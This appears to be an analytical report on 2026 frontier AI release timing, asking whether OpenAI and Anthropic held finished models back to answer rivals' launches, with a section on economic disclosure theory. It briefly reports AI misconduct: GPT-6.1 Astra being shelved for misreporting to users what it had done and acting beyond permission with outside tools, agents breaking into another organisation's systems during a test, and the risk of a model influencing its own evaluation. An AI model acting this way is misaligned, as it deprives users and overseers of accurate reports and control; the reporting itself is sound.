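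The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version. It looked for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none, and later confirmed that its conclusions also appeared to hold for the final model. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, had one week, according to miclchen.

These short tests are evidence against Opus 4.6 having sat finished for long, because a company can easily lend a finished model to testers. If Anthropic had been holding it for an OpenAI launch, it could have given Apollo that time to build its experiments, but it launched without Apollo's assessment. Both groups also worked on early versions, so Anthropic was probably still changing the model when they began. Anthropic ran most of its own published tests on the final version, which would have taken more time.

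Anthropic's staff were in a hurry too. They used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for its own tests, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own evaluation, though it thought the risk was small in this case. It also warned that teams short of time might accept code they don't fully understand. It had promised a separate report on the risk of sabotage by any model more capable than Opus 4.5, but planned to publish the one for Opus 4.6 shortly after the launch. This suggests Anthropic was working towards a date, though OpenAI didn't necessarily influence it.

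Short outside tests don't prove that a model was finished just before launch, because a company may restrict testers' time to keep a finished model secret or avoid awkward findings. Anthropic may also have had a working model of similar ability for much longer. Opus 4.6's public training data ran only to May 2025, and some staff and customers tried the model before release, on dates that the system card doesn't give. But given the January 26 checkpoint, Anthropic could have held the finished version for at most ten days before release, and probably held it for no more than a few.

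OpenAI published no comparable dates for GPT-5.3-Codex. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo and Irregular, a security company, each tested a "near-final, representative version", but does not give the test dates. OpenAI's engineers had used early versions to debug the model's training and manage its deployment, so the model was in use inside the company for some time before launch.

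It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, the level at which its rules require extra safeguards. OpenAI said those safeguards took months to develop, so it can't have started work on them in response to news about Opus 4.6.

On launch day, paying ChatGPT users could run GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own Codex tools, but OpenAI was still working on safe access through its API, the interface that lets other companies build on a model. If OpenAI had been holding a finished model for Anthropic's next launch, it would have had time to finish this work first.

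### GPT-5.5, a week after Anthropic's launch

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, one week after Anthropic launched a new model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*. OpenAI had a motive to respond. Its executives had called Anthropic's rise a "code red" and a "wake-up call" and had shifted their strategy towards business customers, Axios reported.

Outside testing had begun well before Anthropic's launch. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had access to two pre-release checkpoints from April 2 to April 9.

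| Date | Event | Days before GPT-5.5's release |
|---|---|---|
| April 2 | SecureBio gets access | 21 |
| April 9 | SecureBio's access ends | 14 |
| About April 16 | Anthropic launches its latest model | 7 |
| April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 0 |

OpenAI therefore had a working model at least two weeks before Anthropic's launch. The later checkpoint, which OpenAI had held for at least two weeks by the time of release, scored 52% on SecureBio's test of practical virology, higher than any other model the group had tested and any human expert who had taken it. Some Nvidia employees had also been trying the model for several weeks.

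However, the model was not finished on April 9. OpenAI acknowledged that the checkpoints SecureBio tested "differ slightly from the deployed model" but didn't describe the differences, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model. SecureBio had found that rewording a request could weaken the model's refusals, and that the model sometimes refused a task and then partly answered it. Developers can correct such faults with another short round of post-training, but it isn't known whether OpenAI did.

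SecureBio's dates imply that the finished model went unreleased for no more than 14 days, and any later changes or tests would shorten that period. CAISI tested what OpenAI called "a representative launch checkpoint", which may have been closer to the final version, but OpenAI gave no dates for those tests.

The week between the two launches also makes it less likely that OpenAI was holding a finished model to use against Anthropic. The best time to draw attention away from a rival is the day of its launch or the day before, and waiting a week would have left Anthropic with most of the coverage.

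A more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was still working on the launch. Even when it released GPT-5.5 on April 23, it held back API access while it finished additional cybersecurity safeguards, and it added material to the system card the next day. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5.3-Codex without API access, partly for safety reasons. By April this was becoming its usual practice for models that are good at hacking, so the API delay is weak evidence that OpenAI rushed the release to answer Anthropic.

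Anthropic's launch may still have affected OpenAI's timing in the last few days before release. OpenAI could have decided on April 16 to release the model to ChatGPT users without waiting for the API safeguards. There is no published report that it did, and that decision would have changed the release date by days or perhaps a couple of weeks.

### The changing announcement of GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, Google and Meta had launches on September 2, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Almost any date that week would have looked like a response to a rival. OpenAI had given journalists an embargoed draft of its announcement, so it had probably chosen the date before its rivals launched, though it may have heard about their launches in advance.

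*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reconstructs the afternoon of OpenAI's announcement from archived copies of the page. OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, as planned, and then withdrew it. At 3:32 p.m. the company posted a link on X that led to an error message. Sam Altman shared the link again at 3:50 p.m. and blamed "a little snag", but readers still couldn't open it. When the page was working again about an hour later, several of the test scores had changed, and some changed again the next day.

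| Test and model | First version, 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Evening of September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
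| ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model states false things. ExploitBench tests hacking ability. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's earlier model.

The change that most favored OpenAI was in mathematics, where Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 went from 9.8 percentage points to 19.6 and then settled at 14.6. Other changes were less favorable to OpenAI. For example, two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a medical test, and the higher ExploitBench score for GPT-5.6 Sol made the new model look like a smaller advance.

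OpenAI first told Fortune that a bug in its publishing system had caused the delay, then blamed an internet outage, and finally said it could not disclose why it had withdrawn the post. It maintained that the reason was unrelated to the scores.

The company said that scores on most tests vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the software around the model and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimates. It was considering restoring the lower ExploitBench score because the higher one used a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

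Outside experts disagreed about how ordinary this was. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the final hours before a launch because the checkpoint, settings and grading are usually still changing in the last days. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. They also criticised Astra's system card for omitting nearly all details of the hallucination test, including the number of questions.

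Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, was 98.6% in the embargoed draft and 99.99% in the published post. The test setup made a much larger difference. ARC Prize got 99.9% when it gave the model a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard setup.

The changes suggest that OpenAI rushed the announcement more than the model. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so its scores couldn't depend on how ready Astra was, yet its hallucination rate fell and rose again together with Astra's. OpenAI had probably changed the version of the test or the way it was graded, then changed back. Fable 5.1 was only two days old, which left little time to collect and check its results. Companies usually take rivals' scores from published leaderboards, so OpenAI may have changed its source without rerunning any tests. OpenAI attributed the changes to ordinary variation, which fits some of them,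 but Fable 5.1's score swung by almost ten points, which is more than "a few".

Late revisions to scores are therefore ordinary, but publishing figures, replacing them and restoring the originals within about a day suggests poor checking under time pressure. Neither shows how long Astra had existed, since a company could make the same mistakes with a model it had finished a month earlier, particularly if a rival's launch had just forced it to redo the comparisons. Chen's remark is more relevant to how long models wait for release. If developers are usually still changing the checkpoint in the last days before a launch, few models wait long.

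### Cheaper models on September 22

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours of it. All three were cheaper alternatives to the companies' flagship models. Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that Opus 5.5 cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5, released in July, and that Anthropic said it performed on par with Fable 5.1. OpenAI priced API access to its new models 50% below a promotional price it was already offering on GPT-5.6.

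These were the companies' first releases since both called for slower development of the most advanced AI. In mid-September Dario Amodei published a plan to "pace the frontier", and Altman supported it on X. Campbell said of the launches, "I thought we were supposed to be slowing down the frontier". But neither company had promised to stop releasing models, and Nolan did not consider these frontier models, because they were not a major step up in capability.

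Both companies must have been far along with their models before the call for a slowdown. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing so far and that outside groups had evaluated it. It could hardly have trained and tested a new model in the week or so after Amodei's post. The launches therefore don't show whether either company intended to slow down.

Prices are much easier to time than models. A company that learns in the morning of a rival's cheaper product can cut its own prices by the afternoon, if it will accept less revenue. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic were fighting a price war by introducing cheaper models and cutting prices on their most expensive ones. A price war gives each company a reason to respond quickly. Either company could have changed its prices that day in response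 to the other, but building a model takes far longer.

A cheaper product is weak evidence that a company is withholding a more capable model. OpenAI described Sol and Luna as versions of GPT-6 Astra for everyday work, and Astra, the stronger model, had already been public for 19 days. OpenAI attributed the lower prices to improvements in how it ran the models, including reusing earlier computations. It may have had those savings for some time before passing them on to customers, but making a model cheaper to run doesn't necessarily make it more capable.

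Opus 5.5 is slightly more informative. If a cheaper model from a new generation matches the previous flagship, a larger model built with the same methods would probably beat that flagship. Anthropic announced only two more models in the 5.5 family, Sonnet and Haiku, both from its smaller and cheaper lines. An observer could reasonably have suspected that it was also developing a larger one. The name Claude Mythos 5.5 appeared in a leak in early November, but the leak doesn't show what state that model was in on September 22.

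This inference comes from Opus 5.5's capabilities and cost, and it would have been just as strong if OpenAI had released nothing that day. OpenAI did have a newer flagship in development, GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned release it shelved that month, but an outsider could not have learned this from the launch of Sol and Luna or its date.

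## Models held back in 2026 while rivals launched

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both kept strong models from the public while rivals launched theirs. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 for two weeks at the US government's request and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release. Outsiders know about these models because the companies or journalists disclosed them, and launch dates would not have revealed any of them.

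### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24. It first spent 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems, a precaution it had not taken with earlier models. Forty-two days later, on April 7, Anthropic published the system card and announced that it would not release the model to the public.

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview mainly because of the model's hacking ability. In the company's tests, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model, and the company still rated those risks as low.

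Anthropic shared the model through *Claude Project Glasswing*, which had eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. Google's inclusion meant that one of Anthropic's main rivals could use the model two months before the public got anything similar.

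Anthropic had already done much of the product work. It had set prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, promised up to $100 million in free usage, and made the model available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. It still lacked safeguards strong enough for the general public. In a passage Willison quotes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the company said it would first try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model and hoped eventually to release Mythos-class models widely. Willison found the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

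Anthropic may have had other reasons for restricting the model. It was expensive, at about three times the price OpenAI set for its flagship that November, so Anthropic might have struggled to serve it to millions of people. The restriction also brought publicity. But Anthropic then released a model of the same class once it had safeguards, which fits its stated reason.

Rivals launched models while Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. Within two weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI began offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), though the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. On April 23, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to ChatGPT users. If Anthropic had been saving Mythos Preview to counter a rival's launch, that release was an obvious opportunity, but Anthropic didn't take it.

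Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, on June 9, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview and 105 days after its staff began using the early version. On the same day it gave its existing partners an upgrade called Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying model. Anthropic still withheld some of that model's abilities from the public by passing Fable users' requests for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

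The public soon lost access to Fable 5. Later in June, the US Commerce Department banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the order but had to take the models offline. By September 1, the company was releasing a successor, Fable 5.1.

### GPT-5.6 and the US government

OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to launch GPT-5.6 quickly, since its main rival's best models were off the market. Instead, it first released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, as comparable to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

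The White House's cybersecurity and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios said it was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. The Information reported that Sam Altman told staff complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible.

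OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. It knew it might have to release the model in stages but had not expected the government to approve customers individually, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It publicly objected that this kind of process kept the best tools from people who needed them and should not become permanent.

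The wider launch came on July 9, after 13 days. During that time, the government testing body CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said the administration had then approved the launch. A White House official denied this, saying that companies needed no permission and that the timing was entirely their decision.

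The official was technically right, because an executive order of June 2 barred any compulsory licensing of AI models. But OpenAI had just watched the government force Anthropic's models off the market, so refusing the government's request would have been a large risk. That request best explains most of the 13-day delay. Some of the delay might have happened anyway, because OpenAI had been prepared to release the model in stages.

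GPT-5.6 is the closest case in 2026 to a finished model that a company wanted to sell and couldn't. OpenAI had published its system card, built its safeguards and signed up its first customers. Whether the 13-day wait counts as shelf time depends on whether the model needed the government's extra tests. Either way, the wait ended when the talks did, so a rival's launch near July 9 would not explain the date.

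### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, also came out later than it might have. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer, after AI agents in one of its security tests broke into another organisation's systems. It announced the pause on August 18, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI paused even though a rival's refusal to slow down should make pausing a greater competitive disadvantage. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections.

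OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*. The Wall Street Journal had broken the news earlier that day. In the Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) wrote that the launch had been days or weeks away and that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help.

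Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it had also become more prone to continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. These faults make each other worse, because a user can't easily correct an agent that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did.

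The evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests, and the company stood to gain from looking careful. But publicity alone is an unlikely motive, because cancelling a flagship release is expensive. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was never a finished model because it failed part of its testing. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on September 28, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, on September 29. These launches gave a misleading picture of what OpenAI was withholding. Astra was the more important unreleased model, but the dates alone might have suggested that OpenAI had been keeping Sol ready as an answer to Sonnet.

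The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out for paying ChatGPT users and developers on November 17, 50 days after the cancellation. It scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks with many steps, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI figures in Rojas (2026), *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. These figures compare it with the last flagship OpenAI had released, so they don't show whether it was more capable than GPT-6.1 Astra.

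OpenAI was still changing the model just before the launch. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers complained it got stuck in unproductive loops or stopped before finishing a task, and that OpenAI thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements. OpenAI therefore held the final version back for little or no time. It had been without its planned new flagship since October, so it already had a reason to hurry regardless of Anthropic's stock market debut, which Wright had noted was close to the release.

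| Model | Working by | First outside access | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 | April 7, selected partners | None planned; Fable 5 followed on June 9 |
| GPT-5.6 | About late May | June 26, around 20 companies | July 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September or earlier | None announced | Cancelled September 28; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17 |

The table covers only models that the public heard about. If a company cancels a model before announcing a launch date, there is no launch to study and often no news story.

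### Results from models that nobody could buy

In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing research that their unreleased models had produced. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

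On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the results. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

Two days later, Anthropic posted a proof that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved transformation) on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the one containing only zero, into itself. An internal model found a counterexample, so the answer is no, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

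These results are more direct evidence of withheld capacity than any launch date. When launch dates match, observers can only guess what a company had ready, but a correct proof means that something inside the company was able to find it by the day of publication. Outsiders can also check a proof without trusting the company. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of Anthropic's counterexample, and about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

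Each model must also have been working before its results were published, for at least as long as the company took to run it, check the arguments and write them up. OpenAI published its manuscripts 42 days before it released GPT-6.2 Astra. If an early form of that model wrote them, the public waited at least six weeks for the finished version. They could also have come from a separate research model that OpenAI may never release to customers.

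A hard proof may reflect the amount of computing used rather than a stronger model, since a public model might have found the same proof with as much computing. To rule this out, researchers would have to give the best public models the same problems and the same amount of computing. The scale of the October release makes this explanation less likely for OpenAI, but doesn't exclude it. For a single proof such as Anthropic's, heavy computing or an unusually lucky attempt could account for more of the success.

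The results also leave out most of what a customer would want to know:

- **Cost.** Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. One prompt can still set off a very large amount of computing, as o3's expensive setting showed in 2024.
- **Reliability.** On those figures, the model solved or made progress on about 9% of the problems. That is remarkable for open problems in mathematics, but it says little about how often the model would get ordinary work right. Readers of Anthropic's papers know even less, because they see the successes without the number of attempts.
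- **Breadth.** Mathematics is unusually easy to check, so developers can train models on it with clear rewards. A model could be far ahead of the public ones in mathematics and only slightly ahead in writing or legal work.
- **Readiness for sale.** GPT-6.1 Astra shows why this matters. A proof checker catches a false step whether or not the model is honest, but nothing comparable catches an agent that misreports what it did to a customer's files.

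A company could have a model that is extraordinarily good at mathematics and still need months to turn it into a product, or decide not to.

### How long models usually wait

Estimates of the gap between internal and public models range from weeks to more than a year, partly because they measure different things.

*How useful is the information you get*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, is one of the few attempts to put an overall figure on the value of inside information. In it, Buck and Anders asked how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful as a job at a leading AI company. Buck guessed 2.5 months, close to the median view of the company staff he had asked. His guess covers all inside information, including how companies train models to be safe, which he considered more important than early news of new models, so it does not measure how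 long models wait for release.

The post also gives two longer waits from earlier years: seven months for GPT-4, and ten months during which OpenAI kept o1 secret. The ten months run from November 2023, when a project known as Q* already existed, to o1's release in September 2024. That figure measures the age of a research project, and the model customers got was probably much younger.

Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, which means between about late January and late April 2024. Anthropic released the model that June, two to five months later. If the range covers the whole training run, the wait after training ended was closer to two months, and Anthropic would have needed much of that time for testing.

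| Case | Start of the interval | End of the interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice Engine | OpenAI finalises it | OpenAI makes it public | Over a year |
| o1 | Q* known to exist | Release | About 10 months |
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | Release | About 7 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training | Release | 2 to 5 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First wide use by staff | Release of Fable 5 | 105 days |
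| GPT-5.6 | First shown to officials | General release | About 6 weeks |

An average of these intervals would mean little, because some start before post-training and others after it, and because people remember and report the unusual cases. Voice Engine, which had the longest interval, wasn't a candidate for OpenAI's best general model. The list does suggest that recent flagships have reached the public faster than GPT-4 did, even when safety concerns or the government delayed them.

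In interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 10 of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models internal. Six thought it would depend on the company or the government.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 of the 25 interviews, was that a company would not want to give rivals a tool for catching up. Ten participants mentioned limited computing power, because chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. One of them argued that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. At that rate, a company would keep the model for its own researchers unless customers paid more than ten times what the computing cost.

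These forecasts come from only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before Mythos Preview. The question was about a particular kind of model, so the answers don't mean that half of researchers believed companies were already hiding their best systems.

### The case for quick release

Buck and Anders take the opposing view that AI companies now release most models fairly soon after training and testing them, mainly because of competition. They think OpenAI could probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months.

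Money is the main reason companies release models rather than hold them back. Ten of Field and colleagues' participants mentioned the need for revenue or investment. One of them, a startup founder, said that "holding a model back is expensive" and that companies needing to raise another $20 billion every year have to show investors growing sales. On this view, researchers overestimate secrecy because they think about superintelligence rather than the next funding round, which is what concerns executives.

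The cases from 2026 support a weaker version of this argument. OpenAI pressed for a wide release of GPT-5.6 and got one in 13 days. Anthropic built safeguards for a Mythos-class model in about two months. Neither company seems to have withheld a model it considered safe and ready to sell for long. But competition didn't make Anthropic release Mythos Preview when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, and it didn't save GPT-6.1 Astra on the day Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5.

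Both companies could hold these models back partly because they had others to sell. Anthropic still had its Opus models in April, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before it cancelled the successor. A company with a competitive product on the market loses less by holding back a better one. Pressure to launch should be strongest on a company whose public model has fallen behind, as OpenAI's had when the company brought forward the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

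The same reasoning explains how quick releases could end. Buck and Anders expect that if AI speeds up one company's research enough to put it well ahead, the company will feel less pressure to release its best models. It could keep them for its own researchers and sell weaker ones that still beat the competition. Its launches would then reveal less about its unreleased models.

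## Economic models of holding news back until a rival moves

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a firm reveals what it knows and when it keeps quiet. Most of their examples are earnings forecasts, computers and films. The models are relevant to matched launch dates because they lead to opposite conclusions about what a company has ready when it makes an announcement.

### Why a firm can keep quiet

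Suppose investors know that a firm has learned what its new product is worth and could prove it. A firm with the best possible news reveals it. Investors then assume that any silent firm has something worse, so the firm with the next-best news speaks up too, and so on down to the worst, so no firm can hide bad news by staying silent. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, trace this "unraveling" result to work by Grossman, Hart and Milgrom in 1980 and 1981.

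Dye (1985) dropped the assumption that investors know whether the firm has any news in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. A silent firm may have nothing to report, so investors can't assume the worst. This lets a firm with mediocre news stay silent, because investors can't distinguish it from firms that have none.

For example, suppose news is worth anything from 0 to 1, with every amount equally likely, and a firm has news with probability *p*. The firm discloses news worth at least some threshold *t*. Investors value a silent firm at the average of two groups. Firms without news have weight 1 − *p* and an average worth of ½. Firms hiding news have weight *pt* and an average worth of *t*/2. A firm exactly at the threshold does equally well by speaking or keeping quiet, so *t* must equal the value of silence:

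*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*]

This simplifies to *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0. The threshold is about 0.41 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.31 when *p* is 0.8.

The chance that a silent firm is hiding something is 1 − √(1 − *p*), or 29% in the first case and 55% in the second. But anything it hides is worth less than the threshold, because the firm would have announced anything better. If AI companies behaved this way, the models they held back would be their mediocre ones.

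The threshold can also fall without a rival's move. As months pass after a company's last launch, outsiders become more confident that it has something new, so *p* rises. A product worth 0.35 stays hidden when *p* is 0.5 and comes out when *p* reaches 0.8. *The Asset Pricing Implications of Plausible Deniability* (Back, Carlin and Kazempour, 2021) derives this effect for a single firm, whose share price falls the longer it says nothing. If a competitor happened to launch in the week the firm announced its news, the firm would seem to be responding.

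### Waiting for outside news

*Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), extends Dye's model by letting a firm choose when to disclose, knowing that outside news about its market is on the way. In their model, a firm can't take a disclosure back, so if it discloses now, it gives up the chance that the outside news will make it look better than it really is.

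Suppose a firm's own news is worth 0.50, and investors value the firm at 0.45 while it is silent. In a month, outside news will either raise the value of silent firms to 0.60 or lower it to 0.30, with equal chances. If the firm discloses now, investors value it at 0.50 from then on. If it waits, its valuation is 0.05 lower for the first month. It then stays silent after good outside news and is valued at 0.60, or discloses after bad outside news and is valued at 0.50. Its average valuation after the first month is 0.55, which is 0.05 higher than if it had disclosed immediately, so waiting is better if the firm cares about more than one later month.

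Firms in this model delay disclosure, and may all disclose nothing in the period before scheduled outside news. If that news is bad, but not if it is good, it prompts a cluster of disclosures. Acharya developed the theory partly to explain why companies in the same industry tend to issue profit warnings around the same time.

A rival's launch counts as bad news if it lowers outsiders' opinion of the silent company. A strong model can do this by suggesting that the company has fallen behind. It can also raise their opinion by showing that a technique works, which raises hopes for everyone who uses it. In that case, the silent company should wait. OpenAI seems to have treated strong launches as bad news. Within days of Google's release of Gemini 3, Mark Chen revealed that OpenAI had internal models that were as good. A week after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman promised to bring OpenAI's releases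 forward.

Back and colleagues model the outside news as another firm's decision. Each firm has an extra incentive to wait, because the other might disclose good news that raises both firms' valuations. The gap between the two disclosures is shorter on average when the first firm's news is relatively bad. The extra incentive disappears if the firms' values are unrelated, because one firm's news then provides no information about the other. It also disappears if the values are perfectly correlated, because the first disclosure reveals the second firm's value exactly.

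These models assume that good news for one firm is never bad news for the other, which poorly describes companies competing for the same customers. If a strong launch by Google hurts OpenAI, quick replies should follow strong launches rather than weak ones.

The predicted quiet before scheduled news is also hard to find in AI. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's conference, and Google posted its own assistant video half an hour before OpenAI's livestream, though both could have waited to see what the other announced. AI companies may well gain by announcing first to take attention from a rival. The economic models leave out this motive because they assume that investors notice every announcement, however crowded the day.

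### Old news that looks fresh

Outsiders usually can't tell from a launch when the company finished the model. Kolb and Zhou studied how this kind of uncertainty affects disclosure. In their model, a firm's condition switches between good and bad over time, and the firm obtains one piece of proof at a random date. If the proof is dated, a firm with good proof shows it immediately, because waiting would only leave outsiders with a lower opinion of the firm in the meantime. If the proof is undated, the firm may hold it back and later pass it off as new.

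Suppose a technical lead lasts ten months on average and never returns once lost. A firm that obtains proof of its lead today is certainly ahead, but after three months the chance that it still is falls to 74% (e^−0.3). Outsiders who can't see the proof's date may treat it as fresh. A patient firm that outsiders initially rate highly builds up a stock of undisclosed good news.

Firms with old proof release it at random times over a period. If they all released it on the same day, outsiders would discount it as stale, and a firm that waited a moment longer would look fresher than the rest. The random releases continue until outsiders' opinion of silent firms has fallen so far that any firm with good proof shows it immediately.

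Dated outside tests and training-data cutoffs partly show when an AI model was built. The theory suggests that companies would release good news sooner if they had to provide more of this evidence. The theory applies less well to the product, because customers can compare a released model with its competitors that day, and seeming new does not improve an old model's scores. Investors have more reason to care when a model was built, since they want to know how fast the company is improving.

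### Announcing what is not ready

"Vaporware" is the computer industry's name for products that firms announce well before releasing them, if they release them at all. The US Justice Department accused IBM of using such announcements against competitors when promoting its System/360 computers. In 2001 Bayus, Jain and Rao reported that 47% of 123 important software products announced in advance between 1985 and 1995 came out more than three months late.

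Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) studies products that become more useful as more people adopt them. Announcing a new product early persuades some customers to wait for it instead of adopting the existing technology, and this can determine which technology survives. Waiting may be the right choice for those customers and still harm people who have already bought the old product. The overall effect on society is ambiguous.

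Farrell and Saloner considered only truthful announcements. In *Vaporware*, Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005) asked when customers should believe a firm that can lie. In their model, customers either buy an existing product now or wait for a new one, and can't switch after buying. The firm always wants them to wait, whatever the quality of its product, so customers should ignore its announcement if it makes only one.

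The firm has a reason to be honest if it will launch a second product later. If customers initially think every rate of good products from 0 to 1 is equally likely, their estimate of the firm's rate starts at one half, then rises to two thirds after a good first product or falls to one third after a poor one. Innovative firms gain most from being believed later, because they will probably have something good to announce. In equilibrium, only firms above a certain ability admit that a product is poor, while the others lie. Announcements are therefore partly informative, and Choi and colleagues find that customers always do better with them than without.

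Some evidence suggests that announcements do stop people buying. Choi and colleagues cite work by Dranove and Gandal, who found that the announcement of DIVX, a competing video disc format, slowed the adoption of DVDs.

OpenAI's previews of Sora and o3 resembled vaporware because they came months before the products, although the capabilities were real. The motive for announcing early, to keep customers from choosing a rival, is probably weaker in AI than it was for computers or video discs. Someone who pays $20 a month can use a rival's model now and switch later, so they have little reason to wait. A business about to sign a long contract or rebuild its software around one supplier has more reason to. AI companies also launch so often that a broken promise should quickly damage their credibility, yet OpenAI missed its date for GPT-4o's voice mode and kept announcing products early.

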